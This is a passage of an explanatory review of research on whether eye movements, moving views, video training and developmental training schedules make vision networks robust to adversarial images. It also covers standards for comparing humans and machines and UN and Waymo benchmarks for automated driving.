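A machine can also look at one still picture several times, as a person does in free viewing. Researchers have built several systems that do this, partly because they hoped eye movements would explain why adversarial images affect people so little.

The simplest method is to crop the picture. *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) gave the network only the region around the object. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy, 2024) tested two networks that inspect a picture in steps. GFNet starts with a shrunken version of the whole picture and then examines three close-ups, choosing the location of each based on the earlier views. FALcon starts from a grid of points and widens its view around each promising one until the view contains the whole object.

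Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, gave a network several copies of the picture at once, with different resolutions, small random shifts, random noise, and changes of contrast and colour. The shifts imitate microsaccades, the tiny involuntary jumps of the eye during a fixation. The network also combined predictions from several of its inner layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, later attacked this design again, more carefully.

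*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these designs. A transformer divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. This one adds information to each patch from its surroundings at three scales, then fully processes only the patches it selects as fixation points.

How robust each design appears depends a great deal on what the attacker took into account.

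| Design | What the attacker took into account | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, Luo and colleagues | The uncropped picture only | 78.0% |
| Cropping, Luo and colleagues | The crop | 1.8% |
| GFNet, tested by Mukherjee and colleagues | A different network without glimpses | 57.8% |
| Jittered copies, tested by Zhang and colleagues | The design, with a standard attack | 61.8% |
| Jittered copies, tested by Zhang and colleagues | The design, with an attack adapted to it | 10.9% |
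| Selected patches, Akkaya and colleagues | The design, with a standard attack | 3.1% |

The rows differ in their pictures and scoring, so only the two pairs from the same design are directly comparable. In the cropping figures, for example, an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the network's top five guesses.

### Attackers who ignore the eye movements

Cropping helped because it disturbed the perturbation more than it disturbed the object. For small changes, Luo and colleagues treat the network's score as a weighted sum. If T is the crop and w the weights, the score for the correct label after cropping is roughly

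w · T(x) + w · T(δ).

Training on objects of many sizes and in many positions keeps the first part high, but it doesn't keep the second part effective, because the attacker computed δ for the original position and size. The attack reduced the accuracy of the network AlexNet from 78.4% to 0.5%. Cropping the image using a box that a person had drawn around the object raised accuracy to 78.0%, and crops that a program placed where people are likely to look raised it to 70.8%.

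Luo and colleagues also used roughly the smallest perturbation that would cause an error in the uncropped picture, so almost any disturbance might have undone the attack. To cause an error after the crop, an attacker needed a perturbation about five to eight times as large.

When the researchers computed the perturbation for the cropped picture, accuracy fell to 1.8%, and a slight shift of the crop restored it to 76.8%. They concluded that a machine can always escape the attack by switching to a crop that the attacker did not expect. This works against an attacker who prepares for only one crop, but Athalye and colleagues, partly in answer to this work, presented an averaging method that lets an attacker prepare for a whole range of crops.

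Mukherjee and colleagues used a stronger attack, but it also did not take the defence into account. They made the adversarial images against another network, with a budget of 8/255. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 31.5% of the images correctly, compared with 49.8% for FALcon and 57.8% for GFNet. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to both the use of several fixation points and the low resolution of each glimpse.

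The resolution seems to account for much of the effect. GFNet works on pictures 96 pixels wide, and shrinking an attacked picture from 224 pixels also blurs the perturbation. Just shrinking the attacked pictures raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 31.5% to 46.0%. Its accuracy on shrunken pictures without any attack was only 52.4%, so the perturbation was now lowering it by about six points.

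In another test, the attackers shrank the pictures before perturbing them. GFNet's accuracy fell to 34.4%, and the ordinary network's to 13.2%. GFNet therefore kept an advantage that shrinking cannot explain, but it had also trained on small pictures, unlike the ordinary network. The attackers still did not target GFNet itself, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest attacks designed for such networks as future work.

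### Attackers who prepare for them

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their jittered copies with AutoAttack, which did have access to the network. They reported that, without adversarial training, robust accuracy was about 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the best networks in the public ranking, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. A little adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%.

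Zhang and colleagues suspected that the attack had failed for technical reasons. The random changes give the attacker a different gradient on every pass, and the rule for combining the inner layers produces gradients that are hard to follow. The team therefore attacked a copy of the network that simply averaged the layers, and averaged the gradient over many random draws. The resulting images reduced the original network's accuracy from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

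The method is essentially the one used to make the printed turtle, but with random shifts of the picture instead of views of an object. Randomizing the shifts adds little protection if an attacker knows their range.

These figures come from 100 test pictures, with each test repeated ten times. The starting point was below the published 72% because the researchers trained their networks with the released code, and the larger networks were not public. For the same reason, the re-evaluation does not cover the adversarially trained networks. The first version of the re-evaluation allowed perturbations ten times too large. Fort found the error, and the figures above are from the corrected version.

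The result also weakens a popular argument from human vision. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a network will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that make sense to people. Some of the successful attacks looked meaningful, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but the network was still easy to fool. The experiments on animal pictures showed that robust networks often have this property, but it does not make a network robust.

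Akkaya and colleagues report that their design raised average accuracy under attack from 26.3% to 33.3%. The average covers 12 attacks, many of them weak, and one test with random noise. An attacker can pick the attack that works best, so the lowest score is more informative. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the most effective attack reduced the new network's accuracy to 3.1% and an ordinary transformer's to 0.9%. Setting the network to process only about a fifth of the patches raised its lowest score to 16.6%, but reduced its accuracy on clean pictures from 81.9% to 75.4%.

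Even these scores may be too high. The network makes a yes-or-no choice about each patch, which gives the attacker no gradient to follow. The researchers replaced this choice with a smooth approximation during training, but not in their attacks. Zhang and colleagues had made their own attack much stronger by replacing a step of this kind.

The design also differs from human eye movements. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that it selects all its fixation points in a single pass and does not lose detail away from them. The design therefore does not test whether looking at one point after another protects a viewer.

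### Choosing where to look next

A machine might do better if it chose its own views. In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) built a system that sees sharply only around its point of fixation, remembers what it has seen and learns where to look next. On ordinary pictures, it performed better with learned fixations than with random ones. Their aim was to study gaze, and a good strategy for finding information is not necessarily a good defence. If the system's choices are predictable, an attacker can average over its likely fixations.

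A robot that could move around the printed baseball might detect a problem because the network's label would keep changing. The network gave an answer other than "espresso" in 41 of the 100 photographs. The robot could treat this disagreement as a warning and not settle on a label. But networks also change their answers on ordinary video, so the warning would sometimes be false. The disagreement also wouldn't show which label was right, since the network correctly identified the baseball in only ten of those 41 photographs.

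### Head movements in front of a screen

The argument from movement is much weaker for a person at a screen, as the geometry of the 2018 cat-and-dog experiment illustrates. Elsayed and colleagues showed a picture 15.24 cm wide from a distance of 61 cm. Its width in degrees of visual angle was

2 × arctan(7.62 / 61) = 14.2 degrees.

If the picture is 224 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 3.8 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). The centre of the retina can resolve about one arcminute, so a person looking straight at a pixel can see it.

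When the viewer moves her head sideways by a distance m, the picture turns by arctan(m/61) relative to her line of sight. Its apparent width-to-height ratio is multiplied by the cosine of that angle.

| Sideways movement | Turn | Loss of width | Loss in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.9 degrees | 0.01% | 0.03 |
| 10 cm | 9.3 degrees | 1.3% | 3 |
| 30 cm | 26.2 degrees | 10% | 23 |

Moving the head 1 cm barely changes the picture. If the eyes did not turn to follow it, the image would slide across the retina by about 15 pixels, but eye movements can shift it that far too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan give the range of microsaccades as about 2 to 100 arcminutes, or half a pixel to 26 pixels here. The random shifts in their network, up to three pixels in a picture 32 pixels wide, would correspond to up to 80 arcminutes on this screen. Small head movements therefore add very little to the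 shifts that the eyes already produce.

Leaning in has a larger effect. At 40 cm the same picture spans about 22 degrees, so every detail is 50% larger on the retina. Image size changed much more in the stop-sign experiment, where moving the camera from 0.5 to 1.5 metres shrank an A4 print from 24 degrees to 8.

Such changes could disrupt a delicate perturbation, as a slight rotation of the cat image did for a network. But they cannot be the main reason people resist adversarial photographs. People in the 2018 experiment saw each picture too briefly to move their head or eyes usefully, and they still lost far less accuracy than the networks.

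Movement protects a viewer when it changes the image by more than the attacker allowed for. An attack computed for a single view of a panda may fail when the camera moves a step to one side. But if the attacker has painted the panda with a pattern designed for the whole range of views, as Athalye and colleagues did with their turtle, the next view will usually contain the same misleading evidence as the last. If a zoo visitor still recognised the painted panda, it would be mostly because of how her visual system interprets each view, and only a little because of how many views she has.

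## Whether learning from moving views matters more than moving while looking

People may resist adversarial photographs because of what they learned from watching real objects move. If so, an ordinary network's main disadvantage is that it learned from unrelated still pictures, and extra views during the test would not make up for that.

Researchers cannot raise a child on photographs alone, so they vary what networks learn from and then test them on still pictures. They have measured three abilities: recognising an object from a new viewpoint, coping with corruption such as blur or noise, and resisting adversarial perturbations. A network may have one of these without the others. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied networks that change their answer between video frames that look alike. They found that 99.9% of this instability lay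 outside the usual definition of adversarial examples, presumably because a slight movement changes many pixel values by more than the small limit that definition allows. A network could therefore become steady on nearly all such frames and still fail under a gradient attack.

### Picking the odd object out of three views

*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tests how well people and image models match different views of the same object. Its benchmark, MOCHI, contains more than 2,000 sets of three pictures. Two of the pictures show one object from different angles, and the third shows a different object. In the main version of the task, the observer picks the odd one out. The objects include chairs, cars and invented shapes with no name. The two objects in a set often belong to the same category, so naming them would not help.

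More than 500 people completed 35,000 trials. Because some trials offered three choices and others two, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1:

(a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the share of correct answers and c the share expected from guessing. People scored 78% on this scale, which means about 85% correct answers when there are three choices. The best image model, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%, or about 63% correct. DINOv2 learns from still images without labels. Making it thirteen times larger had raised its score by only 12 points, so at that rate it would need to grow more than a thousandfold again to match people.

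The researchers even helped the models by training a small classifier on other sets from the same category. The classifier used a model's outputs to judge whether two pictures showed the same object.

Part of the human lead came from how people looked at the pictures during the test. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who saw such pictures for less than 100 milliseconds did only about as well as the models, as did people who only glimpsed objects in unusual poses. These people had also spent their lives learning from moving views, so past learning cannot have been enough to beat the models without time to look.

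### A network trained on many views of a scene

A network trained on multiple views has matched human performance on this task. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested VGGT in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*. VGGT learns from sets of pictures taken at different places in the same scene. It is trained to estimate where each camera stood and how far away each visible point is. The researchers compare these signals to what people get from having two eyes and sensing their own movement.

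VGGT never trained on the odd-one-out task, so the team needed another way to obtain an answer. The network gives each pixel a depth and a confidence. In simplified form, the training loss for a pixel with depth error e and confidence k is

k × e − α log k,

where α is a fixed number. High confidence makes an error more costly, but the second term discourages the network from being unconfident everywhere. The loss is lowest when k = α/e, so halving the expected error doubles the best confidence. Two views of one object share many points, which help to fix its depth, while views of two different objects share few or none. The researchers therefore gave VGGT the three pictures in pairs and took the odd one to be the picture whose pairs produced the lowest confidence.

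VGGT scored 83.0% on the rescaled measure and people scored 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The version of DINOv2 used as VGGT's first stage scored 28.5% by itself.

This is the best evidence that training on many views can produce human-level judgements of shape from still pictures, but VGGT and DINOv2 differ in more than their training pictures. VGGT also learned from depths and camera positions that its trainers supplied, and it can compare two pictures while processing them, whereas DINOv2 processes each one separately. The researchers also obtained DINOv2's answers differently, by measuring how similar its outputs were. Three other networks of the same general kind as VGGT fell short of human accuracy, so training on many views does not guarantee success.

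Many of the trials that were hard for people were also hard for VGGT. Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by how much higher VGGT's confidence was for the matching pair than for the others. Human accuracy rose from 63.0% in the group with the smallest confidence gap to 92.5% in the group with the largest (correlation 0.83). They also recorded the first of VGGT's 24 layers from which the answer stayed correct. People took about 3.2 seconds on the trials that VGGT solved in the earliest layers and 4.2 seconds on those it solved in the latest (correlation 0.80).

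Averaging over groups of trials removes much of the noise, which makes such correlations look stronger. Across single trials, with VGGT's confidence held constant, the correlation between layer and reaction time was only 0.16. Bonnen and colleagues accept that the match may reflect trial difficulty rather than a shared method, because people move their eyes from point to point while VGGT makes a single pass.

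They ran no adversarial attack, so VGGT's 83.0% is a result about viewpoint only. An attacker with access to the model could look for a perturbation that lowers its confidence in the matching pair, and nothing in its training was designed to prevent that.

### Video training and degraded pictures

Video supplies changing views without depth measurements. In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) trained a network called VITO on pairs of frames from the same 2.56-second clip. VITO learned to produce similar outputs for the two frames and different outputs for frames from other clips. It takes one image at a time, so the researchers could test it on still images.

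They compared VITO with an ordinary network and a robust network of the same basic design. One test used the sets of similar video frames described earlier, in which the object becomes harder to recognise away from the chosen frame. Another used pictures that have to be recognised by shape, and measured error consistency with people, adjusted for how well people agree with each other.

| Network | Accuracy on the chosen frame | Accuracy up to ten frames away | Error consistency with people |
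|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ImageNet | 67.7% | 52.4% | 0.33 |
| Robust, ImageNet | 65.2% | 51.6% | 0.39 |
| VITO, video | 70.6% | 57.2% | 0.42 |

VITO was the most accurate throughout, but its accuracy fell only slightly less than the others' between the two frame tests. It lost 13.4 points, compared with 15.3 for the ordinary network and 13.6 for the robust one. Its advantage was larger under the strongest fog, motion blur and similar corruptions, where its accuracy held up about ten points better than the ordinary network's.

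Training on video does not always help. R3M, a network trained on first-person recordings, had an error consistency of only 0.05 and recognised just 13% of clean ImageNet pictures. Parthasarathy and colleagues suspect that its recordings covered too few kinds of object. They had selected VITO's clips to match the ImageNet categories, so some of VITO's success may come from the choice of clips rather than from movement.

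*Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) removes that difficulty by training a video model and an image model on the same recordings. On a collection of altered ImageNet-style pictures, the video model scored 34% and the image model 30%. The video model led by 12 points on restyled pictures, 9 on sketches and 4 on silhouettes. This suggests that learning across frames made it rely more on shape.

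Both studies support the training explanation for corruption and changes of style. Neither result extends to adversarial perturbations, and Parthasarathy and colleagues chose tests that were as natural as possible.

### An infant's blurred start

Babies' early experience also differs from a network's in that their vision starts out blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, combined decades of measurements into a schedule of how vision develops from birth to age 25. They filtered the training pictures to follow this schedule, so the network learned first from poor images and then from gradually sharper ones. All the tests used full-quality pictures or deliberately damaged ones.

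When shape and surface conflict, as with the cat in elephant skin, adults go by shape about 96% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary network. The developmental schedule raised the network's rate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. The version that went by shape 70% of the time was also slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures than the network without the schedule (65.0% against 63.0%), but a version that did so 83% of the time lost about four points of accuracy.

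Contrast mattered most. In smaller experiments, a schedule that changed only contrast raised reliance on shape from 34% to 73%, while one that changed only blur raised it to 41%. Lu and colleagues explain that faint parts of an image mostly carry surface texture, so removing them early pushes the network towards large outlines. The network relied less on shape when it saw the same stages in random order than when it saw them in order of age.

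The team also attacked the networks with three gradient methods. At the strongest setting, the schedule raised accuracy from 17% to 40% under the fast gradient sign method, from 13% to 32% under a related one-step attack, and from 11% to 39% under projected gradient descent. These are adversarial tests, whereas the study's "black-box attacks" are random noise and so test robustness to corruption. A stronger set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, might lower the figures. Adversarially trained networks also did well against the gradient attacks but did worse than the developmental networks on random noise.

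The study shows that a network's training history can affect its resistance to attack even if it never trains on adversarial images. It doesn't show that movement has this effect, because the training pictures were still images. Lu and colleagues suggest adding first-person video as a later step.

### Straighter paths through a video

Work on perceptual straightening gives the clearest idea of how moving views might lead to robustness. A video traces a path through the space of possible pictures, with one point for each frame. If xₜ is frame t, the step to the next frame is vₜ = xₜ₊₁ − xₜ, and the curvature at that point is the angle between one step and the next:

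cₜ = arccos[ (vₜ · vₜ₊₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) ].

Suppose a bright dot crosses a strip of three pixels. The frames are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the steps between them are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). The angle between these steps is 120 degrees, so the path in pixel space bends sharply even though the dot moves steadily. If a visual system instead recorded the dot's position as 1, 2, 3, the path would be straight, and the system could predict the next position by repeating the last step.

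Experiments since 2019 indicate that people's perception of natural video changes along a straighter path than the pixel values do, and recordings from monkeys' early visual cortex show the same tendency. *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories*, a conference abstract, reports that the effect was substantially stronger in perception than in the neural recordings.

Ordinary networks generally do not straighten natural video, but most adversarially trained ones do. In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026, first presented in 2023), Harrington, DuTell and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered curvature in every pair of object-recognition networks they compared. Most of the adversarially trained networks ended with straighter paths than the pixels. Networks designed to withstand corruption or small shifts of the picture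 did not show the effect.

Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, confirmed that adversarial training straightens the paths of a network's representations of natural movies, and found that training with random pixel noise does too. Their robust networks had learned only from still photographs, so straightening does not require experience of movement. Finding it in people is therefore not evidence that they acquired it by watching things move.

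A network can also be robust without straightening video. Harrington and colleagues examined a network whose first stage imitates the early visual cortex. Others had reported that it resists attacks better than an ordinary network, but its later stages made the paths more curved. Robust networks that outline the objects in a picture did not straighten video either, probably because their output has to change whenever something moves.

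### Training a network to straighten its paths

Niu, Savin and Simoncelli (2024), in *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*, tested the link in the other direction. They turned each CIFAR-10 photograph into a three-frame sequence by sliding or resizing a window over it while the colours changed gradually. One network learned to make its path through each sequence as straight as possible, using the loss

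L = −average of cos cₜ,

with extra terms to stop it from giving every picture the same output. A second network of the same design learned to give similar outputs for all the frames in a sequence. The researchers then froze both networks and trained a simple classifier on their outputs.

The straightened network was more accurate under projected gradient descent attacks of up to 500 steps, at every budget tested, and about equally accurate on clean pictures. It also withstood random noise better. Adding the straightness loss to four other methods of learning without labels made each more robust. In a related experiment with moving digits, shuffling the frames ruined the learning.

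Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that learning from orderly change causes adversarial robustness. But the comparison was with other networks that learn without labels, not with adversarially trained networks, which set a much higher standard. The movement was also artificial. Sliding a window over a photograph resembles shifting one's gaze, and enlarging the photograph resembles leaning in, but neither reveals depth or the hidden side of an object. If such training explains some of human robustness, a child might gain it from scanning flat pictures as well as from walking around objects.

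Recent studies have mostly used straightening for other purposes. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, gave videos of possible and impossible events to four image networks never trained on video. The paths were straighter for the possible events at every layer examined, which is further evidence that still pictures can teach a network something about natural change. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) penalizes curvature to help a system plan its actions, and *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) uses smooth paths as a sign that a model keeps track of what moves where. None of these studies measures resistance to attack.

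### Motion illusions in video networks

If video training gave networks human-like vision, they might also make some of the same mistakes about motion that people do. In *Video DNNs do not see motion illusions*, Maechler and Soni (2025) tested this with the double-drift illusion. A striped patch moves across the screen while its stripes drift at right angles to its path. Seen from the corner of the eye, the patch seems to travel in a direction between the two motions.

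The researchers compared which displays the networks treated as similar with which displays people did. People treat an illusory path like a real path in the direction they perceive. The video networks instead grouped the displays by the patch's actual path at every layer, and blurring the frames to imitate peripheral vision made no difference. One of the networks was trained on a large collection of videos of human actions.

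The result fits the earlier finding that SlowFast hardly shifted its estimate of an object's position after it was shown drifting stripes. Training on video evidently does not make a network combine motion and position as people do. But this is weak evidence about robustness. On one account, the illusion arises because people compensate for noisy signals from peripheral vision, and a network that receives exact pixel values has no such noise to compensate for.

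### The experiment that would separate training from viewing

Kong and Norcia (2021) addressed the question most directly in *Are Models Trained on Temporally-Continuous Data Streams More Adversarially Robust?* They trained some networks on frames from cameras worn by infants and others on ImageNet, then tested both groups with adversarial attacks on a task that involved sorting infant-camera frames into 26 classes. The networks trained on infant video were more robust under several training methods.

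However, the test frames came from the same collection as the infant training video, so those networks had the advantage of familiar rooms, toys and camera quality. A network trained on video without labels may also beat an ordinary classifier because of the lack of labels rather than the video. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, found that networks that learn from images without labels are generally more robust to attack than a network trained with labels.

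The case for blaming the training data is strong for viewpoint, moderate for corruption and still weak for adversarial perturbations. Training clearly affects resistance to attack, since adversarial training can raise robust accuracy from zero to more than 70%, but that training uses still pictures. Machines therefore don't need moving views to become robust to attack. People might still become robust through moving views, since children aren't trained on adversarial images.

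Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle this question. Researchers would train three copies of a network by the same method: one on video frames in their natural order, one on the same frames shuffled, and one on an equal number of unrelated stills of the same kinds of object. They would then test each copy on photographs from a different collection, using the strongest attacks they could design for that copy. They would repeat the test with several glimpses of each photograph and with video of real objects, and let the attacker prepare for the extra views.

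If the network trained on ordered frames resisted attacks on single photographs much better than the other two, it would have learned something protective from movement. If all three did equally badly on single photographs but improved when given more views, their weakness would be due more to the usual test conditions.

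## Which human task to measure a machine against

To compare a network with people, researchers must decide which task to give the people, and "people are more robust" means something different for each task. Lepori and Firestone note that some researchers want a benchmark for human-level performance, while others want to know which aspects of perception people and machines share. A task that suits one of these aims may be useless for the other.

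Wichmann and Geirhos make a similar distinction between a tool and a model. A network that sorts photographs for a search engine is a tool, and it only has to sort them correctly. A network that models human vision also has to do worse on the pictures that people find difficult. The same network can be excellent in one role and poor in the other, so a single ranking of networks is a poor measure of either.

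### Four human tasks

| Human task | What the person has that a one-frame classifier lacks | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief look at a picture | A lifetime of seeing, and time for some feedback | Mechanism: whether people and machines process a single glimpse alike | What the picture really shows, or whether a machine is safe to use |
| Free viewing of a picture | Also eye movements and time to think | Labels: whether the original label still fits an altered picture | Why people succeed, or whether a machine is safe to use |
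| Natural viewing of an object | Also depth, hidden sides and a choice of viewpoint | Whether an altered object misleads a viewer who can move | Whether the machine handles any single view worse than a person |
| A whole job, such as driving | Also context, caution and the ability to act | Safety in use: whether a machine does the job as safely as a person | Whether the machine sees as people do |

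Showing people each picture only briefly suits claims about mechanism because it removes most of the benefit they get from looking longer. The experimenter must also justify an exposure time, which has no equivalent in a network that makes one pass over each picture. Wichmann and Geirhos therefore limit their question to core object recognition, the fast and seemingly effortless sorting of objects into everyday categories such as cat or car. That leaves out much of what people do by sight, such as finding their own cat among a dozen others. Mistakes people make after seeing a picture for a fraction of a second also don't show that its label is wrong.

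Free viewing is better for checking labels. If people who can look at an altered photograph for as long as they like still call it a panda, it is probably fair to expect a machine to answer "panda" too. But the result does not explain how people succeeded, because they could have used eye movements, feedback or reasoning. It also does not show how well they would do with limited time, such as at a road junction.

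With natural viewing, researchers can check the answer against the object itself. But if a person can walk around the printed turtle while a network gets one photograph of it, the comparison doesn't show whether any advantage comes from better vision or better views, as in the panda example.

Driving involves more than reading signs. A driver who cannot read a sign can slow down, and one who misses it may still stop because of the line on the road or the crossing traffic. A self-driving car may also have aids that a human driver lacks, such as laser sensors or a map that marks every stop sign. The car could therefore match a good driver's safety record even if its camera is easy to fool, and could fall short even if it isn't.

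### Rules for a fair comparison

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, set out a checklist:

1. Isolate the property in question, since people and networks differ in many ways at once.
2. Make the test conditions as equal as possible, and state any differences that remain.
3. Distinguish a mechanism that is enough for a task from one that the task requires.
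4. Test whether the finding holds for other tasks and other pictures.
5. Resist the assumption that a machine must solve a problem in the human way.

They illustrate the last point with a task they expected to be hard for networks, finding a closed outline among loose lines, because people are thought to do it by following the whole contour. A ResNet-50 got 99.95% right, while people got about 88%. But the network's accuracy dropped almost to chance on some new versions of the pictures, including ones with thicker lines or lines of another colour. A second network, which could use only patches 33 pixels wide from pictures 256 pixels wide, scored close to 90%. It often relied on the loose end of a short line, a local clue that the designers had left in the pictures by accident.

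Another experiment by Funke and colleagues closes a gap between people and machines that remained after Firestone's allowances for the limits of each. In the earlier work, networks with at most six layers could hardly learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, even with a million examples, and some researchers concluded that the task needs feedback. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, trained it on 28,000 examples of each problem, and found that it did well. Same-or-different problems were still harder than spatial ones when the network had only 1,000 examples. But people come to such a test after years of practice, so even this result does not show that they would learn faster than the network if both started from nothing.

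Unequal test conditions can by themselves create a difference between people and machines. In the test with shrinking patches of photographs, which were chosen using people's answers, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 had dropped by 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for networks. When Funke and colleagues used a network's answers to choose the patches, the network's accuracy dropped by 0.99. Comparisons using adversarial images need the same care, because experimenters nearly always choose those images for fooling a network.

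The form of the answer also matters, because a network that must pick from 1,000 labels has a harder task than a person who picks from two. Ollikka and colleagues removed this difference by comparing only the network's scores for the two labels that people saw. They also left out backgrounds, which made the images somewhat less realistic but meant that a change in accuracy between poses could come only from the rotation.

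### The competent and careful driver

Regulators have had to choose a human standard for machines that see while moving. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

For the most familiar dangers, the regulation sets a physical requirement and leaves people out of it. Suppose a slower car cuts in ahead. Let v be the speed at which the automated car is closing on it, and let the time to collision be the gap divided by v. The automated car must avoid a crash whenever

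time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

provided that the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The first term is the time to collision that a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s² straight away, and the second allows for a short delay. At a closing speed of 10 metres a second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres.

In situations that such clauses do not specify, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. An annex offers two mathematical models of this driver as guidance. Regulators use them to separate crashes that a good driver could have prevented from those that nobody could have prevented.

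In the simpler model, the driver starts to notice a cut-in when the other car moves more than 37.5 cm from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 32 metres in those 1.15 seconds. A real driver would have time for roughly four fixations, so this standard is much closer to natural viewing than to experiments that flash a picture and then mask it.

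In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) compared both models with real drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes on American roads in which another car had cut in sharply, removed the driver's braking, and let each model brake instead. The simpler model generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed three times. The other model braked much earlier, perhaps because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues judge that the simpler model falls short of a competent driver and the other is overly careful.

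The choice of recordings biases this test, much as choosing pictures because a network failed on them does. All 38 drivers had avoided a crash, so on that measure a model could only equal them or do worse. Dangerous events in the original collection were also identified partly by how hard drivers braked, so it may have left out drivers who saw the other car coming and slowed gently, although they might be the best examples of careful drivers.

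The models have a more basic limitation when the question is machine vision. They receive the positions and speeds of both cars as numbers and never process an image, so they can represent a driver who reacts late but not one who mistakes a lorry for a bridge.

### The new rules and their status

A broader set of UN rules covers any system that does all the driving under stated conditions, including driverless cars. UN News (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle forum had adopted them. The binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object by then.

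For countries that work under a separate agreement, such as the United States, China and Canada, the forum produced a matching text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Each country decides whether to write this template into its own law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Under both texts, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does so mainly through a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on this argument and on monitoring cars in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

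The careful driver is therefore defined less precisely than in the earlier regulation. Under a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the driver is a general concept, and manufacturers would explain how they apply it. They could use a driver model, rules of good behaviour or some combination, with no approach presumed better than another. A full guidance document dated 13 November went to the forum's session that month (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This flexibility suits a job as varied as driving, but two manufacturers could each claim to match a careful driver and mean different things.

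### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, tests its software in simulated conflicts that another road user starts. It compares the software with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes two measures: how often each crashes and how often a crash would cause injury.

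The model's response time comes from data on human drivers who were watching the road when a conflict began. In simplified form,

response time = a + b × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time is how long the danger takes to become clear. People respond quickly when a car swerves in front of them and more slowly when one drifts across. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering a, which is like comparing the software with a quicker part of the population. At 50 km/h, a driver who responds 0.2 seconds sooner starts braking almost 3 metres earlier.

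This adjustment makes explicit which human standard the machine is measured against, a choice that image experiments often leave unstated. "Human performance" on a set of pictures usually means the average of all participants, including people who were tired or bored. A driver who is always alert and never looks away is a stricter standard than the average driver, which seems right for a safety test.

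### Whether the driving rules cover attacks

The rules cover deliberate interference, but mostly separately from the comparison with a human driver. Regulation No. 157 requires manufacturers to guard against tampering and foreseeable misuse by the driver, and has a separate section on cyber security. The new rules also require cyber security and safeguards against misuse, according to Inside Global Tech.

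It is less clear whether any of this covers stickers on a stop sign. *UN Regulation No. 155*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), defines vehicle cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". The stickers do not touch the car, but a camera is an electronic component, and under the regulation manufacturers should also consider relevant threats beyond those it lists. An authority could read the definition either way. It could also treat a defaced sign as a foreseeable road condition, regardless of who defaced it or why.

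A comparison of ordinary safety records would hardly detect the problem. Let m be the chance that a car makes a dangerous mistake at a normal junction, s the chance at a junction with an altered sign, and q the share of junctions with such signs. The overall chance is

(1 − q) × m + q × s.

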